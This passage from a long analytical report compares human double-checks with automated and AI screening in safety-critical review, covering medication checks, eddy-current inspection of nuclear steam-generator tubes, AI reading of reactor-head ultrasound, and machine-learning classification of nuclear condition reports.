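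According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2020), the same study found fewer and less serious errors when nurses did a double check that the rules did not require. A nurse who asks for help with a worrying dose may get a real check instead of just a signature. The nurses who ask may also simply be more careful, since they were not randomly assigned.

Older evidence also slightly favours double checks. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison in which 2.12 errors occurred per 1,000 medicines after double checks and 2.98 after single checks. If each double check in that comparison also took 6.4 minutes, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That could be a good use of time for chemotherapy but not for vitamin tablets. A review by Koyama and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking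 to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them randomised, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

Part of the difficulty is that nurses can follow a double-check rule without checking independently. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, report that nurses can comply with the rule more than 90% of the time while only about 1% of checks are fully independent. Nurses skip or shorten checks when they are busy, cannot find a colleague or see little risk, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. An observer in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, called the second check "performative at best". One nurse there asked why anyone should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

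*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a safety review at a British nuclear company whose two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff assumed that someone else would spot any error, and some did not like to challenge a person who outranked them. Watson and Sides are consultants who developed their own framework for improving such checks, and they give no error rates. Still, their account shows that engineers shirk too, as do students who will never see their partner again.

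### Keeping the second check useful

Blinding checkers to each other's work has the most direct support. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The experiment compared two ways of using two people, so we can't conclude from it whether either was better than using one. Nuclear plants already use a version of independent checking, in which a primary and a secondary analyst read the same inspection data and a resolution analyst settles their differences.

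A plant could also hide the monitor's flags from reviewers by mixing the flagged reports back in with the rest. In the earlier batch of 10,000 reports, reviewers would have to read about 145 more, which would take 12 extra hours at five minutes each. Faults would then appear in one report in 200 instead of about one in 2,000, and reviewers could not treat the lack of a flag as reassurance. The maintenance team would still need the flags immediately, so the reviewers would have to work from copies.

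Individual feedback is hard to give honestly, because a plant would need seeded faults to score each person. Telling people they are accountable is not always enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

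None of these experiments isolates the effect of naming one person as responsible, but there is a good practical argument for doing so. If two people each read half of the reports and catch 80% of the faults in their half, they find 80% overall. If both read every report and each catches 55% of the faults, together they find about the same number but take twice the hours. A plant that cannot prevent loafing would do better to divide the reports between two people than to have both read them all.

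Having two people do the same check makes more sense when they have different information. Cymek and colleagues note that people loaf more when their contributions are redundant, when nobody can tell who did what, and when a colleague performs well. Reviewers with different data are less likely to miss the same faults, and each has reason to think their own work matters. But they have to talk to see how their findings fit together. A sensible compromise is for each to write down their findings before they talk.

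The laboratory results apply best to the silent reading before the meeting. In the 2016 experiment, a partition separated the partners and they were not allowed to speak, whereas people meet to combine what they know. Brennan and Enns (2014), in *When two heads are better than one*, cite earlier research in which pairs outperformed individuals, and distinguish gains from interaction from gains that come simply from having two independent chances. The Berlin experiments allowed only the second kind of gain. A screening committee at a nuclear plant might gain more through discussion than any of these pairs could, or lose more by deferring to its most senior member.

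Experience on the job could also change the size of the loss. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports the robot researchers' view that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and that they need to test skilled workers in real workplaces. A plant could run such a test on its own weekly review. Managers could seed some faults, have staff record their findings before the meeting, and then count how many of the faults the best single reader caught, how many the readers caught between them, and how many were still on the list of findings when the meeting ended.

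## Tests of inspectors and software on known faults

In nuclear inspection, testers build equipment with known flaws, and then professional inspectors and software examine the same data. The testers compare which flaws each missed to calculate h, the share of the software's misses that a person catches. These tests are more realistic than experiments on students because the people are working inspectors doing their usual job. A plant that seeded faults into its own weekly review would be using the same method.

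The main example comes from a mock-up of a nuclear steam generator at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Eleven commercial teams searched its data for flaws in December 2000, and Argonne later ran inspection software on the same data. The results are dated because the software followed hand-written rules, while newer tools learn from examples, but they still allow a direct comparison between people and software.

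### Looking for cracks with eddy currents

In a pressurised-water reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin metal tubes in a steam generator and boils clean water on the outside. A cracked tube can let the radioactive water escape. During shutdowns, inspectors pull a small coil through each tube. Alternating current in the coil creates circulating currents, called eddy currents, in the tube wall. A crack disturbs them and changes the coil's impedance, its opposition to the alternating current, by about one part in a million. Instruments can measure this easily, but dents, deposits and the steel plates that hold the tubes in place also change the signal. An analyst has to judge whether a crack caused the signal from the size and shape of its trace on a screen.

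The inspectors used two probes. A bobbin coil moves at about half a metre per second and covers every tube from end to end. A rotating coil advances at just over a centimetre per second and gives a more detailed picture, so inspectors use it where the bobbin coil has detected a possible fault or works badly.

*Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin*, a 2009 Argonne report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the mock-up and the human results. In a round-robin test, several teams examine the same specimens. The mock-up had 400 tubes of nine sections each, with about 300 flaws across the 3,600 sections. Roughly half of the flaws went more than 80% of the way through the tube wall. The builders grew most of the cracks in a corrosive solution. They also put dents and deposits on sections with no flaw, so that analysts could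 not treat a deposit as a sign of a crack. Specialists from industry, Argonne and the NRC checked that the signals resembled those from real plants.

### What the eleven teams detected

Each team had five members. A primary and a secondary analyst read all the data separately. If either reported a flaw, two resolution analysts reviewed it, and a fifth analyst decided when those two disagreed. If neither reported a flaw, the resolution analysts did not review the data, and the fifth analyst checked only a sample of 40 sections, about 1% of the mock-up.

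The detection rates below are for cracks that extend 60% of the way through the wall. They come from curves that Argonne fitted to the teams' final reports.

| Location and type of crack | Probe | Cracks detected | False alarms on flawless sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open stretches of tube, outer surface | Bobbin | 85% | 0.1% |
| Support plates, outer surface | Bobbin | 70% | 1.7% |
| Support plates, inner surface | Bobbin | 95% | 44% where the tube was dented |
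| Tube sheet (the thick plate that holds the tube ends), inner surface | Rotating | 75% | 6% |

The teams did better on the most dangerous cracks. At the supports and in the open stretches, they detected more than 95% of cracks severe enough to make a tube leak or burst at three times its normal pressure load. But results varied between teams, even though they all had the same data and instructions. For cracks at the tube sheet that went 60% of the way through the tube wall, the best team detected about 80% and the worst about 60%.

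The 95% in the third row overstates how well analysts could see the cracks. Most of the inner-surface cracks at supports were in dents, and analysts learn to flag almost any suspicious dent for checking with the rotating coil. They flagged 44% of the dents that had no crack, so many of the real cracks would have counted as detected even if analysts couldn't see them.

The rotating coil screened out most of the false alarms, but it also led analysts to dismiss some real cracks that they had already flagged. Most of these were less than halfway through the wall, but one was a short crack 99% of the way through. It gave a strong signal of 4.5 to 8 volts on the bobbin coil but only about 0.2 volts on the rotating coil, and teams dismissed it. NRC estimated that the tube would have leaked well below three times its normal pressure load. Even a better instrument can therefore cause a reviewer to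 cancel a correct flag. Still, the overall record was good, and analysts using the rotating coil were right 98% of the time on 17 deep outer-surface cracks with strong bobbin-coil signals.

### When resolution analysts overrule their colleagues

Argonne looked more closely at three cracks whose bobbin-coil signals were hard to read. With eleven teams, that gave 33 decisions:

| Outcome for the team | Decisions out of 33 |
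|---|---|
| All analysts reported the crack | 13 |
| Resolution analysts dismissed a colleague's correct report | 13 |
| Resolution analysts reported the crack although at least one colleague had not | 4 |
| All analysts missed it | 3 |

The teams' final reports were right in 17 of the 33 cases. If a report from either of the first two analysts had counted as a detection, the teams would have been right in at least 26. The NRC suggests it might be prudent to limit the resolution analysts' influence on decisions about cracks of this kind.

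Argonne picked these cracks as examples of disagreement, so the ratio of 13 wrongly dismissed to 4 rescued does not describe resolution analysts' work in general. The analysts also remove false alarms, which a table of real cracks cannot show. Still, these cases support the concern from the earlier calculation that experienced reviewers who can cancel flags may lose more faults than they add. A safer rule for signals that are hard to interpret would be to let a single analyst's report trigger another inspection, with a different probe if possible.

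### Software on the same tubes

Argonne tested a widely used Zetec program on the bobbin-coil data. The NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, which Argonne completed in 2012 and the NRC published in 2016, explains how the program works. The program locates the supports and tube ends, filters the data and picks out signals above a voltage limit. It then applies rules to each signal, for example checking whether its phase angle, which depends on the flaw's depth, is in the range expected for a crack. Engineers tuned the settings on 25 of the 400 tubes before running the program on all of them, so the test was not fully blind.

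The engineers could apply one set of rules to a stretch of tube or several overlapping sets:

| | Flaws missed at supports | False alarms at supports | False alarms in open stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 23 | 49 | 81 |
| Several sets of rules | 12 | 93 | 175 |

With the extra rules, the software found 11 more flaws at the supports but raised 44 more false alarms, or four for each extra flaw. It detected a larger share of cracks there than the human teams did with several sets of rules and a smaller share with one, though the differences were fairly small. In the open stretches, the software did better than the teams with either of its settings.

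The software also raised many more false alarms. At the human rate of 0.1%, an average team would have raised about two across all the open stretches, compared with 81 or 175 for the software. This comparison is a bit unfair to the software, because its total includes repeated flags at the same spot and some flags from magnetic markers near the tube ends, which the analysts had been told to ignore. Even so, the gap is large enough that the detection curves alone do not show that the software was better at telling cracks from noise, because the analysts might also have found more cracks if they had raised as many false alarms.

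Small changes to the software's settings reduced detection. For the open stretches, the engineers raised the voltage limit from 0.5 to 0.6 volts in one set of rules and to 0.7 in the other, and detection fell measurably. It also fell when they set the software to ignore flaws less than 10% deep, and fell furthest when they made both changes. Plants make adjustments like these to cope with noisy data. Background noise in field data from seven plants was typically about 0.7 volts, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in the mock-up, so a plant would probably have to choose between a higher limit and many false alarms.

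### Did people and software miss the same flaws?

NRC compares the software with the eleven teams using detection curves. These show how often each missed a crack of a given depth, but not whether they missed the same cracks, so h cannot be calculated for the teams from these curves.

People would probably have caught some of the faults the software missed. Many of these faults gave weak signals, which are hard for anyone to detect, but nearly all the strong signals it missed in the open stretches came from *intergranular attack*, corrosion that spreads along the boundaries between the metal's grains. These signals vary too much to fit the program's rules, and Argonne found no settings that detected them reliably. The human teams easily found this kind of damage once it was more than 40% deep, although the mock-up had only 13 examples. The software also missed a crack whose signal was clearly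 visible on screen, because the signal's phase angle was outside the permitted range.

A sample table in the software report allows a rough estimate of h. It lists 27 flaws in the 25 tubes used for tuning, with an expert analyst's verdict on each and whether the software flagged it. The software, running with raised voltage limits, missed 8 flaws. The expert had reported 6 of those 8, which gives an estimated h of 0.75, while the expert's detection rate for all the flaws was 0.89 (24 of 27). This fits the argument that a person's overall detection rate overstates h when the same faults are hard for both the person and the software. But with only eight misses, the 95% range for h is about 0.35 to 0.97. The expert's analysis was also not fully blind, and the expert was probably better than a typical analyst.

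The two flaws that both missed were a patch of intergranular attack 60% deep and a crack at the tube sheet 98% of the way through the wall. The table lists no bobbin-coil signal for either flaw, so a second person reading the same data could not have found them, though a different probe might have.

The US industry's guidelines at the time allowed software to replace the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both. A plant that replaced both was supposed to use two programs with different detection methods, and the guidelines recommended that at least one human team also check how the software had classified its signals. To qualify, a program had to show with 90% confidence that it detected at least 80% of each type of flaw. A program that found 11 out of 11 flaws of a given type just met this standard. False alarms did not count against a program in this general qualification, so vendors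 had a reason to favour sensitive settings.

### AI in reactor-head inspection

Newer software has taken over the first reading of the data in at least one kind of inspection. The steel lid of a pressurised-water reactor has 60 to 80 small openings for the tubes through which operators control the reaction. Inspectors scan the openings with ultrasound to detect cracks from their echoes. According to *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), in the EPRI Journal, published by the power industry's research institute, the data for one lid is equivalent to about four miles of images, of which perhaps a quarter of an inch needs a closer look. An analyst takes about 90 minutes per opening, or 90 to 120 hours for the whole lid.

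The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) trained an AI model on scans of real components from cancelled or decommissioned plants, with virtual flaws added to the scans. In field trials, the model flagged about 3% of the data. If it catches every flaw, flaws are about 33 times as common in the flagged data as in the full set, which should help analysts stay alert. Developers froze the model after its approval so that it always gives the same output for the same data.

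Vattenfall, a Swedish utility, used the system at two units of its Ringhals plant in 2025. Sweden required a blind test on specimens with hidden flaws, in which the AI had to detect every flaw before the analysts could see any data. It did, and every analyst who then took the test with its help passed. This standard is stricter than 80% detection, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of flaws, which EPRI Journal does not give. If there were 30, finding them all would show only that the miss rate is probably below 10%, by the rule of three. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for the test and no score for analysts working without the AI. The test is therefore good evidence that the AI can find known flaws, but it does not show how much the analysts added.

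The plant's analysts did not trust the AI at first and checked all of the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was not missing anything, and during the second outage they relied on it from the start. A few days of agreement is weak evidence for that confidence, though it may well be justified. If a lid has no flaws, or only one or two, an analyst will agree with the AI almost everywhere whether it misses 1% of flaws or 30%. Analysts can still open the unflagged data, but if they stop doing so, h falls to zero for flaws the AI misses, and nobody will learn about a miss until a later inspection or a leak. Vattenfall could keep some of this protection with little extra work by having analysts read a random sample of the unflagged scans with a few known flaws mixed in.

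EPRI's staff say that the AI does the easy, monotonous work and leaves the hard judgments to people, which is true only of the data it flags. The AI also judges that the other 97% contains nothing, and a mistake there has the most serious consequences.

### Faults that nobody trained for

The NRC's software report warns that rule-based programs can miss new or unexpected forms of damage when the data used to set them up has no examples of them. It recommends keeping human analysis in the process, especially where software replaces both analysts. Learned monitors that look for departures from normal operation partly avoid this problem, but they still depend on their inputs.

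In the simulated pump tests described earlier, Villarreal and colleagues kept seven of the simulator's 46 readings, chosen partly by watching how the plant responded to pump malfunctions. They tested for six malfunctions: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure on each of two pumps. Besides the anomaly detector, they trained a second network to identify the fault, using 500 simulated examples of each malfunction with severities from 0.1% to 50%. In 27 test runs of an hour each, the two models together did well at detecting when a malfunction began and identifying it.

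When the researchers added the leaking heat exchanger tube, the second network lacked the correct label as well as some of the readings, because it could choose only among the labels in its training data. More examples of seal failures would not have helped. An engineer with access to the other 39 readings might have noticed the leak, but the researchers did not test any people, so this study gives no value of h.

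People may not be much better at recognising unfamiliar faults. According to the NRC's round-robin report, analysts expect flaws to look a certain way at each location and may not investigate a signal that does not fit. All eleven teams missed wear that extended almost halfway through a tube wall at one support, where the signal was barely visible. The round-robin also could not test how analysts respond to unexpected kinds of damage, because their training manual listed the kinds in the mock-up and showed examples of the signals.

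### Why test scores may be too high

The analysts knew they were being tested. They had just passed an exam on the mock-up, an Argonne observer was present, and they faced no penalty for a reasonable number of false alarms. About one section in twelve had a flaw, far more than an analyst would expect in most working plants. The radiologists in the earlier study by Evans and colleagues missed far more cancers in the clinic than in a test session, and tube analysts could show a similar gap. Motivation does not affect software, so a test like this may overstate people's performance more than software's.

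The flaws may also have been easier to find than real ones. Argonne included a cracked section only if eddy currents or a dye test had already shown the crack, so the test left out cracks that neither method could detect. The mock-up's lower noise probably made shallow cracks easier to find, too. Analysts detected machine-cut slots more often than corrosion cracks of similar depth, and NRC concludes that tests using such slots give unrealistically high detection rates for deep cracks. A plant that inserts artificial faults into its own reviews would also get unrealistically high detection rates if those faults were cleaner than real ones.

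The true depths of the flaws were also uncertain. Argonne cut open only a few dozen tubes and estimated the other depths with an algorithm that was typically off by about 15 percentage points. This casts more doubt on the detection rate at a given depth than on whether a flaw was there.

Testers can plant only faults that someone has thought of, and this limit is the hardest to remove. They can partly overcome it by doing deliberately what Villarreal and colleagues did with the leaking tube, leaving one kind of fault out of both the software's training and the inspectors' briefing. If people caught more of those faults than the software did, that would be direct evidence for the common claim that human reviewers are better at noticing the unexpected.

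## Multi-team review of condition reports at nuclear plants

Testers who plant flaws know the right answers. The teams that review problem reports at nuclear plants several times a week do not, but their work is much closer to the weekly reviews that other utilities hold. US rules oblige a nuclear plant to identify and correct conditions adverse to quality promptly, and to find the cause of any significant one and stop it from recurring, as Mandelli and Wang explain in *Integrating Data and Causal Reasoning to Automate Root Cause Analysis*. Plants meet this duty through a *corrective action programme*. Workers write condition reports, and teams of staff classify each one, assign it and track it until someone has dealt with it. A typical US plant receives 10,000 or more a year, on anything from a cracked pavement to potentially unsafe operating conditions, according to NEI's *CAP Intelligent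 Advisor*. (NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, is the industry's trade association.)

Most of the public detail on automating this work comes from EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022). Nuclearn, a company that sells such software, wrote it for EPRI, so its estimates of costs and human error should be treated with some caution. One plant in its survey handled about 9,000 reports a year and spent $1.01 million screening them, or roughly $112 each. Five or six people met four times a week, averaging about 43 reports a meeting, with input from another 20 to 30 colleagues.

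### From the worker's report to closure

Suppose a worker starts an auxiliary feedwater pump, which supplies the steam generators with water if the main pumps fail, and finds it leaking oil. The worker describes the leak in a condition report and answers a set list of questions. *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges, 2021) shows that at Exelon, then the largest US nuclear operator, these included whether the problem might affect nuclear safety or involve tampering. If the worker wipes up the oil and writes nothing, later reviewers won't know about the leak unless they learn of it some other way. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) therefore directs inspectors to check that staff report even minor problems.

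Next, the worker's manager checks that the report is clear and accurate and does not understate the problem. Control room operators also need to hear about the problem quickly, because they have to decide whether the pump could still work in an emergency and, if not, what to do in the meantime.

The screening committee, which draws on several departments, decides how serious the condition is, how thoroughly to investigate it, which group will be responsible for it and what work to order. The committee should catch problems that the worker and the manager have underrated. For example, an engineer might realise the leak could starve a bearing of oil, and a maintenance planner might know the backup pump is already out of service. Committee members or specialists also decide whether the plant has to tell the regulator, and whether the leak counts as a *maintenance rule functional failure*, meaning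 that equipment covered by a federal maintenance rule could not do its required job. They add trend codes, labels that staff use to count similar problems later. At some plants, coordinators in each department do the screening instead of a committee.

A management review group of middle and senior managers then rechecks the classification, reviews priorities and trends, and can send a report back, which should catch the committee's mistakes. Finally, the owner group investigates, has the pump repaired and closes the report. If the condition was significant, the plant should also check later that the repair worked. Even after good screening, a problem may not be properly fixed. At the Summer plant in South Carolina, an emergency diesel generator failed because a condition adverse to quality had not been corrected, and the NRC listed this among the five possible accident precursors it identified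 in 2023.

Everyone who reviews a report after the worker writes it relies on that written account, so the misses they can prevent are mostly serious problems that somebody reported but look minor on paper. These are rare. In a November 2021 update on the Exelon project, also titled *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project*, Alvey, Miller and Al Rashdan (2021) counted about 409,000 reports since 2017. About 4,200 (1%) were in the top three of five severity levels, and 244 (about one in 1,700) were in the top two.

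### How a classifier learns to screen reports

A text classifier learns from tens of thousands of past reports and the decisions people made about them. Its developers have to hide anything staff added to a report after the decision, such as the result of the investigation. Otherwise the classifier will do well in tests but fail in real use, when that information does not exist yet.

The classifier also has to turn words into numbers. The simplest method is to count them, which ignores word order. A report that contains "valve" once and "failed" twice, for example, probably concerns equipment. Newer models give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "pump" and "seal", and large language models adjust each word's numbers to fit the sentence around it. Exelon's developers split the text into phrases of one to three words, estimated from past reports how strongly each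 phrase pointed to a significant problem, and used a small neural network to combine these estimates with the worker's yes-or-no answers.

EPRI advises against hand-written keyword rules. A rule that treats "high-pressure safety injection" as a sign of danger will also flag a report that an operator was late for training on that system.

For each decision, the classifier gives an answer and a confidence score. As in the READY procedure described earlier, only reports whose answers score above a chosen threshold skip committee review. EPRI suggests that people also review reports on sensitive matters, such as safety culture, and any report unlike those in the training data, because a classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence about something new.

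The committee's past decisions serve as the right answers for both training and testing the classifier. If the committee underrated a report and the classifier rates it correctly, that counts as an error by the classifier. The tests therefore measure how closely the classifier matches the committee's decisions, and cannot show how often either one misses a serious problem.

### The 96% threshold

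Plants automate only high-confidence reports because a mistake usually costs more than a correct decision saves. Let V be the saving from a correct automation, C the cost of a wrong one and p the probability that the software is right. Automation pays when p × V is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + V)

In EPRI's example, a correct automation saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, so the threshold is 2,400 / 2,500, or 96%. Of 100 reports with 96% confidence, 96 would save a total of $9,600 and the other four would cost $9,600. At 95%, they would save $9,500 and cost $12,000, a net loss of $2,500.

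The formula is sound, but the example's costs don't suit decisions about severity. About 99% of Exelon's reports fell into the two lowest severity levels, so software that called every report minor without reading any would be right 99% of the time. On EPRI's figures, it would save $9,900 for every 100 reports and lose only $2,400, so the plant would do best to stop screening for severity. Any plant that thinks this screening is worthwhile must put the cost of underrating a serious report above $9,900. If that cost is $100,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%. EPRI notes that plants usually count only direct costs, such as the cost of reclassifying a report, and not the cost of an equipment failure that might follow.

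The formula also leaves out human error. EPRI recommends judging software against people, who it estimates are 95% to 99% accurate on most decisions. The comparison is reasonable, but the estimate is anecdotal, and a low benchmark helps a company that sells the software. If people got 2% of the same reports wrong, at the same $2,400 each, the threshold would fall to about 94%. But the software takes over the reports that are easy for it, and these are probably easy for people too, so people's error rate on them is likely to be lower than their average.

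EPRI advises starting well above the calculated threshold. Confidence figures are often too extreme, especially if a model has partly memorised its training data, and one conspicuous mistake could make users stop trusting the system.

Exelon's design shows why confidence scores need checking. A score below 50% for significant impact meant no further review, a score from 50% to 80% sent the report to a system engineer, and a higher score sent it to the committee. If those scores were true probabilities, some reports with nearly even odds of being significant would get no review, whereas EPRI's example would skip review only below 4%. The scores probably overstated the risk, because the developers preferred false alarms to misses. In testing, the full system missed 2% of real issues and 20% of its flags were false, compared with 6% and 3% for the neural network alone.

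Alvey and colleagues also warn against judging such systems by overall accuracy, because a model could be 99.8% accurate on data with very few real issues without ever finding one.

### Small errors across many fields

Software handles a condition report correctly only if it gets every field right. If it is right 95% of the time on each field and its errors are independent, it will get about 86% of reports entirely right with three fields (0.95³) and about 60% with ten (0.95¹⁰). To get 95% of ten-field reports entirely right, it would need about 99.5% accuracy on each field.

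Published results from one plant give little sign that the software's errors cluster in a few badly written reports, which would leave more of the others correct. The software was right on priority in 96.9% of reports and on severity in 83.1%. If the two kinds of error were independent, both fields would be right in 80.5% of reports, and the actual figure was 80.0%. At 9,000 reports a year, that leaves about 1,800 with at least one of the two fields wrong.

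How much a software error matters depends on which field of the condition report it affects. If the software sends a report of an oil leak to the wrong maintenance team, that team can pass it on. But if the software classes the leak as minor, it may be months before anyone looks at it again.

### What the surveyed utilities had automated

EPRI surveyed eight utilities, without naming them, in a report published in June 2022. Three sent no response and had published nothing, which leaves five:

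| Utility | What the software did | Status in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identified functional failures; screening software in development | First part in use since late 2019; screening pilot due in early 2022 |
| D | Recommended priority, severity and owner | In use since August 2020 |
| E | Predicted priority | Pilot in 2020, about 79% accurate; not good enough to automate |
| G | Assigned trend codes, identified functional failures and screened reports | All trend codes since mid-2019; about 20% of screening after summer 2021 |
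| H | Would recommend screening decisions and corrective actions | First version planned for 2022 |

Utility A's project matches Exelon's, which aimed to cut screening effort by about 80% at first and eventually by 95%. Utility D, the plant with the 80.0% result, used IBM's Watson software and initially trained it on only 750 reports. EPRI reports that the plant eliminated the committee's meeting and that members now dealt with reports by exception. EPRI puts the new cost at about $13 a report, down from $112. The new figure is close to the software's annual cost of $125,000 divided by 9,000 reports, so it seems to leave out the time people still spent.

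Utility G went furthest. About 20% of its roughly 20,000 reports a year, or around 4,000, skipped the screening committee and went straight to management review. EPRI states that the software was 100% accurate on their severity, but doesn't say how many were checked or how. For more than a year before the change, the software had filled in recommended answers for the committee to confirm or correct. EPRI considers this a robust test. But the automation bias experiments described earlier suggest that some people will accept a wrong answer already on the form, so the committee may have agreed with the software more often than it would have if the form had been blank.

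Idaho National Laboratory developed MIRACLE (Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries) for use at many plants. It gives a confidence score for whether a report describes a condition adverse to quality. In *MIRACLE*, Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues promise savings equal to several full-time staff and performance 5% better than rival products, but give no test results for either.

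A more informative experiment used data from two utilities. A model trained on the first utility's reports scored 84% on that utility's data and 77% on the second's. A model trained on the second utility's reports scored 90% on its own utility's data and 75% on the first's. A model trained on both did at least as well as each utility's own model. Classifiers evidently learn, in part, how a particular company writes and classifies its reports. Today's language models would probably interpret the text much better than these systems from 2020 and 2021, but they would still have to learn each plant's thresholds for classifying reports.

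### Sampling, audits and drift

Once reports skip the committee, a plant needs another way to find the software's mistakes. EPRI advises sending a random sample of these reports through the ordinary process, without telling reviewers which ones they are. It suggests sampling 5% to 10% in the long run, and more when the system is new or has just changed. The sample also provides fresh training data. A plant should never retrain its software on the software's own decisions, because this would reinforce its existing mistakes.

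Sampling can measure common errors well but is weak on rare, serious ones. Suppose 4 of Utility G's 4,000 automated reports each year were serious problems classed as minor. A 10% sample would miss all four about two-thirds of the time. If people misclassify 1% to 2% of reports on important fields, as EPRI estimates from experience, they would also wrongly disagree with the software on about 4 to 8 of the 400 sampled reports. EPRI acknowledges that when the software is about as accurate as the people checking it, it is hard to tell which one made an error. An independent reviewer would have to settle each disagreement.

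EPRI recommends recording the threshold, model version and data behind every automated decision so that an auditor can reconstruct it. Software can also save each report as the automated system left it and compare it with the final version. The comparison shows every correction staff made, however small, but not the mistakes nobody noticed.

The software can also get worse when the reports change, even if no one modifies it. EPRI calls this *data drift*. Managers may change the definition of a significant condition, a maintenance outage may bring many unusual problems, or a new phone app may lead workers to write shorter descriptions. Even renaming "Mechanical Maintenance B" as "Valve Maintenance One" could lead to wrong predictions. A committee can adapt to most of these changes after reading a memo, but a classifier may need new examples and retraining. Until then, a plant can raise the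 threshold, sample more reports or have people screen the affected kinds. EPRI also recommends an emergency stop that returns all reports to manual screening, which works only if the plant still has people who can do the screening.

EPRI is less consistent about whether plants need to monitor the software. It calls monitoring critical, but also suggests that a plant could save money by omitting it and relying on conservative thresholds or on automatic triggers that return work to people. But triggers themselves require some monitoring, and a threshold stays conservative only as long as the software's confidence scores remain accurate.

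Few utilities seem to have followed the stricter advice. In its survey, EPRI found no specific quality control methods in any of the projects and no utility that monitored its system as core company software, although it also reports that Utility A had some monitoring. Most utilities relied on people who still reviewed nearly all of the software's output. That protected them at the time, but it protects them less as more reports skip the committee.

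### Adoption and regulation by 2026

Nuclear plants were using AI widely by 2026, but it is less clear how many condition reports still reached a committee. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, by ScottMadden, a consultancy that advises nuclear operators, covers more than 60 uses of AI, including in corrective action, at more than ten US operators and draws on a survey completed in February 2026. About 60% of the systems were in active use but had no measured operating benefit. ScottMadden asks whether every condition report still needs to reach the committee, which suggests that at many plants they still did. It does not say how many plants had automated screening or what share of reports skipped review.

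Idaho National Laboratory's publications also suggest partial adoption. *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) estimated that screening costs $1.53 million per reactor each year and that AI could save $0.88 million of this, or 58%. It described classification as one of the methods closest to ready for use, despite scarce and inconsistent labels. The laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) still listed automating corrective action programmes under recent research, not among its examples of current industry use.

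The NRC has no special rules for this software. EPRI reported in 2022 that the agency had given the first systems little attention and seemed likely to concentrate on AI that directly affects plant operation. An assessment the NRC published in October 2024 found the agency's existing framework generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. An NRC working group then took up recommendations on 71 regulatory guides, including one for guidance on testing AI systematically for rare events, which would be useful here because serious reports are so rare. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that international regulators have concentrated instead on AI that monitors plants in real time.

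Under the NRC's current inspection procedure, in force since 1 September 2026, inspectors judge a corrective action programme by its results. They look for serious problems that the plant failed to record or gave the wrong priority, regardless of who or what made the decision. The inspection requirements do not mention AI. A plant may therefore automate its screening, but it is still responsible if the software classes a serious report as minor.

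Inspectors now have less time to find such a report. The previous version, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), budgeted about 250 hours for a team inspection every two years. The new one budgets 64 to 81 hours every three years. Inspectors will follow up at least seven individual issues a year instead of four, but the total time for team inspections, follow-ups and trend reviews still falls by about a third at a two-reactor site, from roughly 220 hours a year to 146. Outside checks are shrinking while some plants are cutting their own, although years of good results may justify lighter inspection.

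### What committees catch once software has screened the reports

Neither EPRI's survey nor the two Exelon presentations report how many errors people caught after automation. Some of this information must exist, because people at Utility D could see the software's answers next to their own, and managers at Utility G could send an automated report back for a second screening. Counting those corrections would give a minimum for the number of errors people caught.

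It would be only a minimum, because the software, the committee and the managers all read the same text. If the worker wrote "small oil leak" about a large one, all three might class it as minor. But someone on the committee may know more than the worker wrote. To find out how often this happens, a utility could take old reports that looked minor at the time but turned out to describe the start of a serious failure. It could mix them with ordinary reports and give them all to the software and, separately, to committee members who did not remember the cases. The right answers would then come from what happened to the equipment, not from an earlier committee's opinion. As in the test of weekly reviews suggested earlier, members could record their verdicts before they meet, so that the utility could separate the benefit of discussion from the harm of social loafing.

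NEI notes that screening decisions may depend on who reviews a report and how experienced they are, and EPRI adds that different people classify identical reports differently. Software applies the same standard every time, but this means it repeats a mistake on every similar report, whereas a committee with different members the next week might classify the second report correctly.

### Patterns and shared knowledge

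The meetings are useful for more than classifying reports. People who read every report may notice that three minor leaks in a month involve the same batch of seals. They also learn what other departments are worried about, and can tell colleagues things that nobody has put in writing. Automation could weaken these benefits even if it classifies every report correctly, because routine reports are the first to skip the committee, and patterns often consist of routine reports.

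Software can take over some of this work. MIRACLE assigns topics to each report by analysing which words tend to occur together. Given an invented report about an evacuation siren that did not sound in a diesel generator bay, it ranked emergency planning and communication equipment highest, well ahead of diesel generators. Staff can then plot how often each topic comes up each month, across years of reports that would be too many for a committee to reread. This may well be better than manual trend coding, which EPRI estimates from experience has an error rate of 25% or more in some cases.

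But counting topics is better at finding repeats of one kind of problem than at connecting different kinds. At the Turkish power plant described at the start, the warm bearing and the missing lubrication order would be separate topics, and the missing order would not have produced a report. A modern language model might connect the two if both had been reported, but a maintenance planner could mention the missing order even if no one had reported it.

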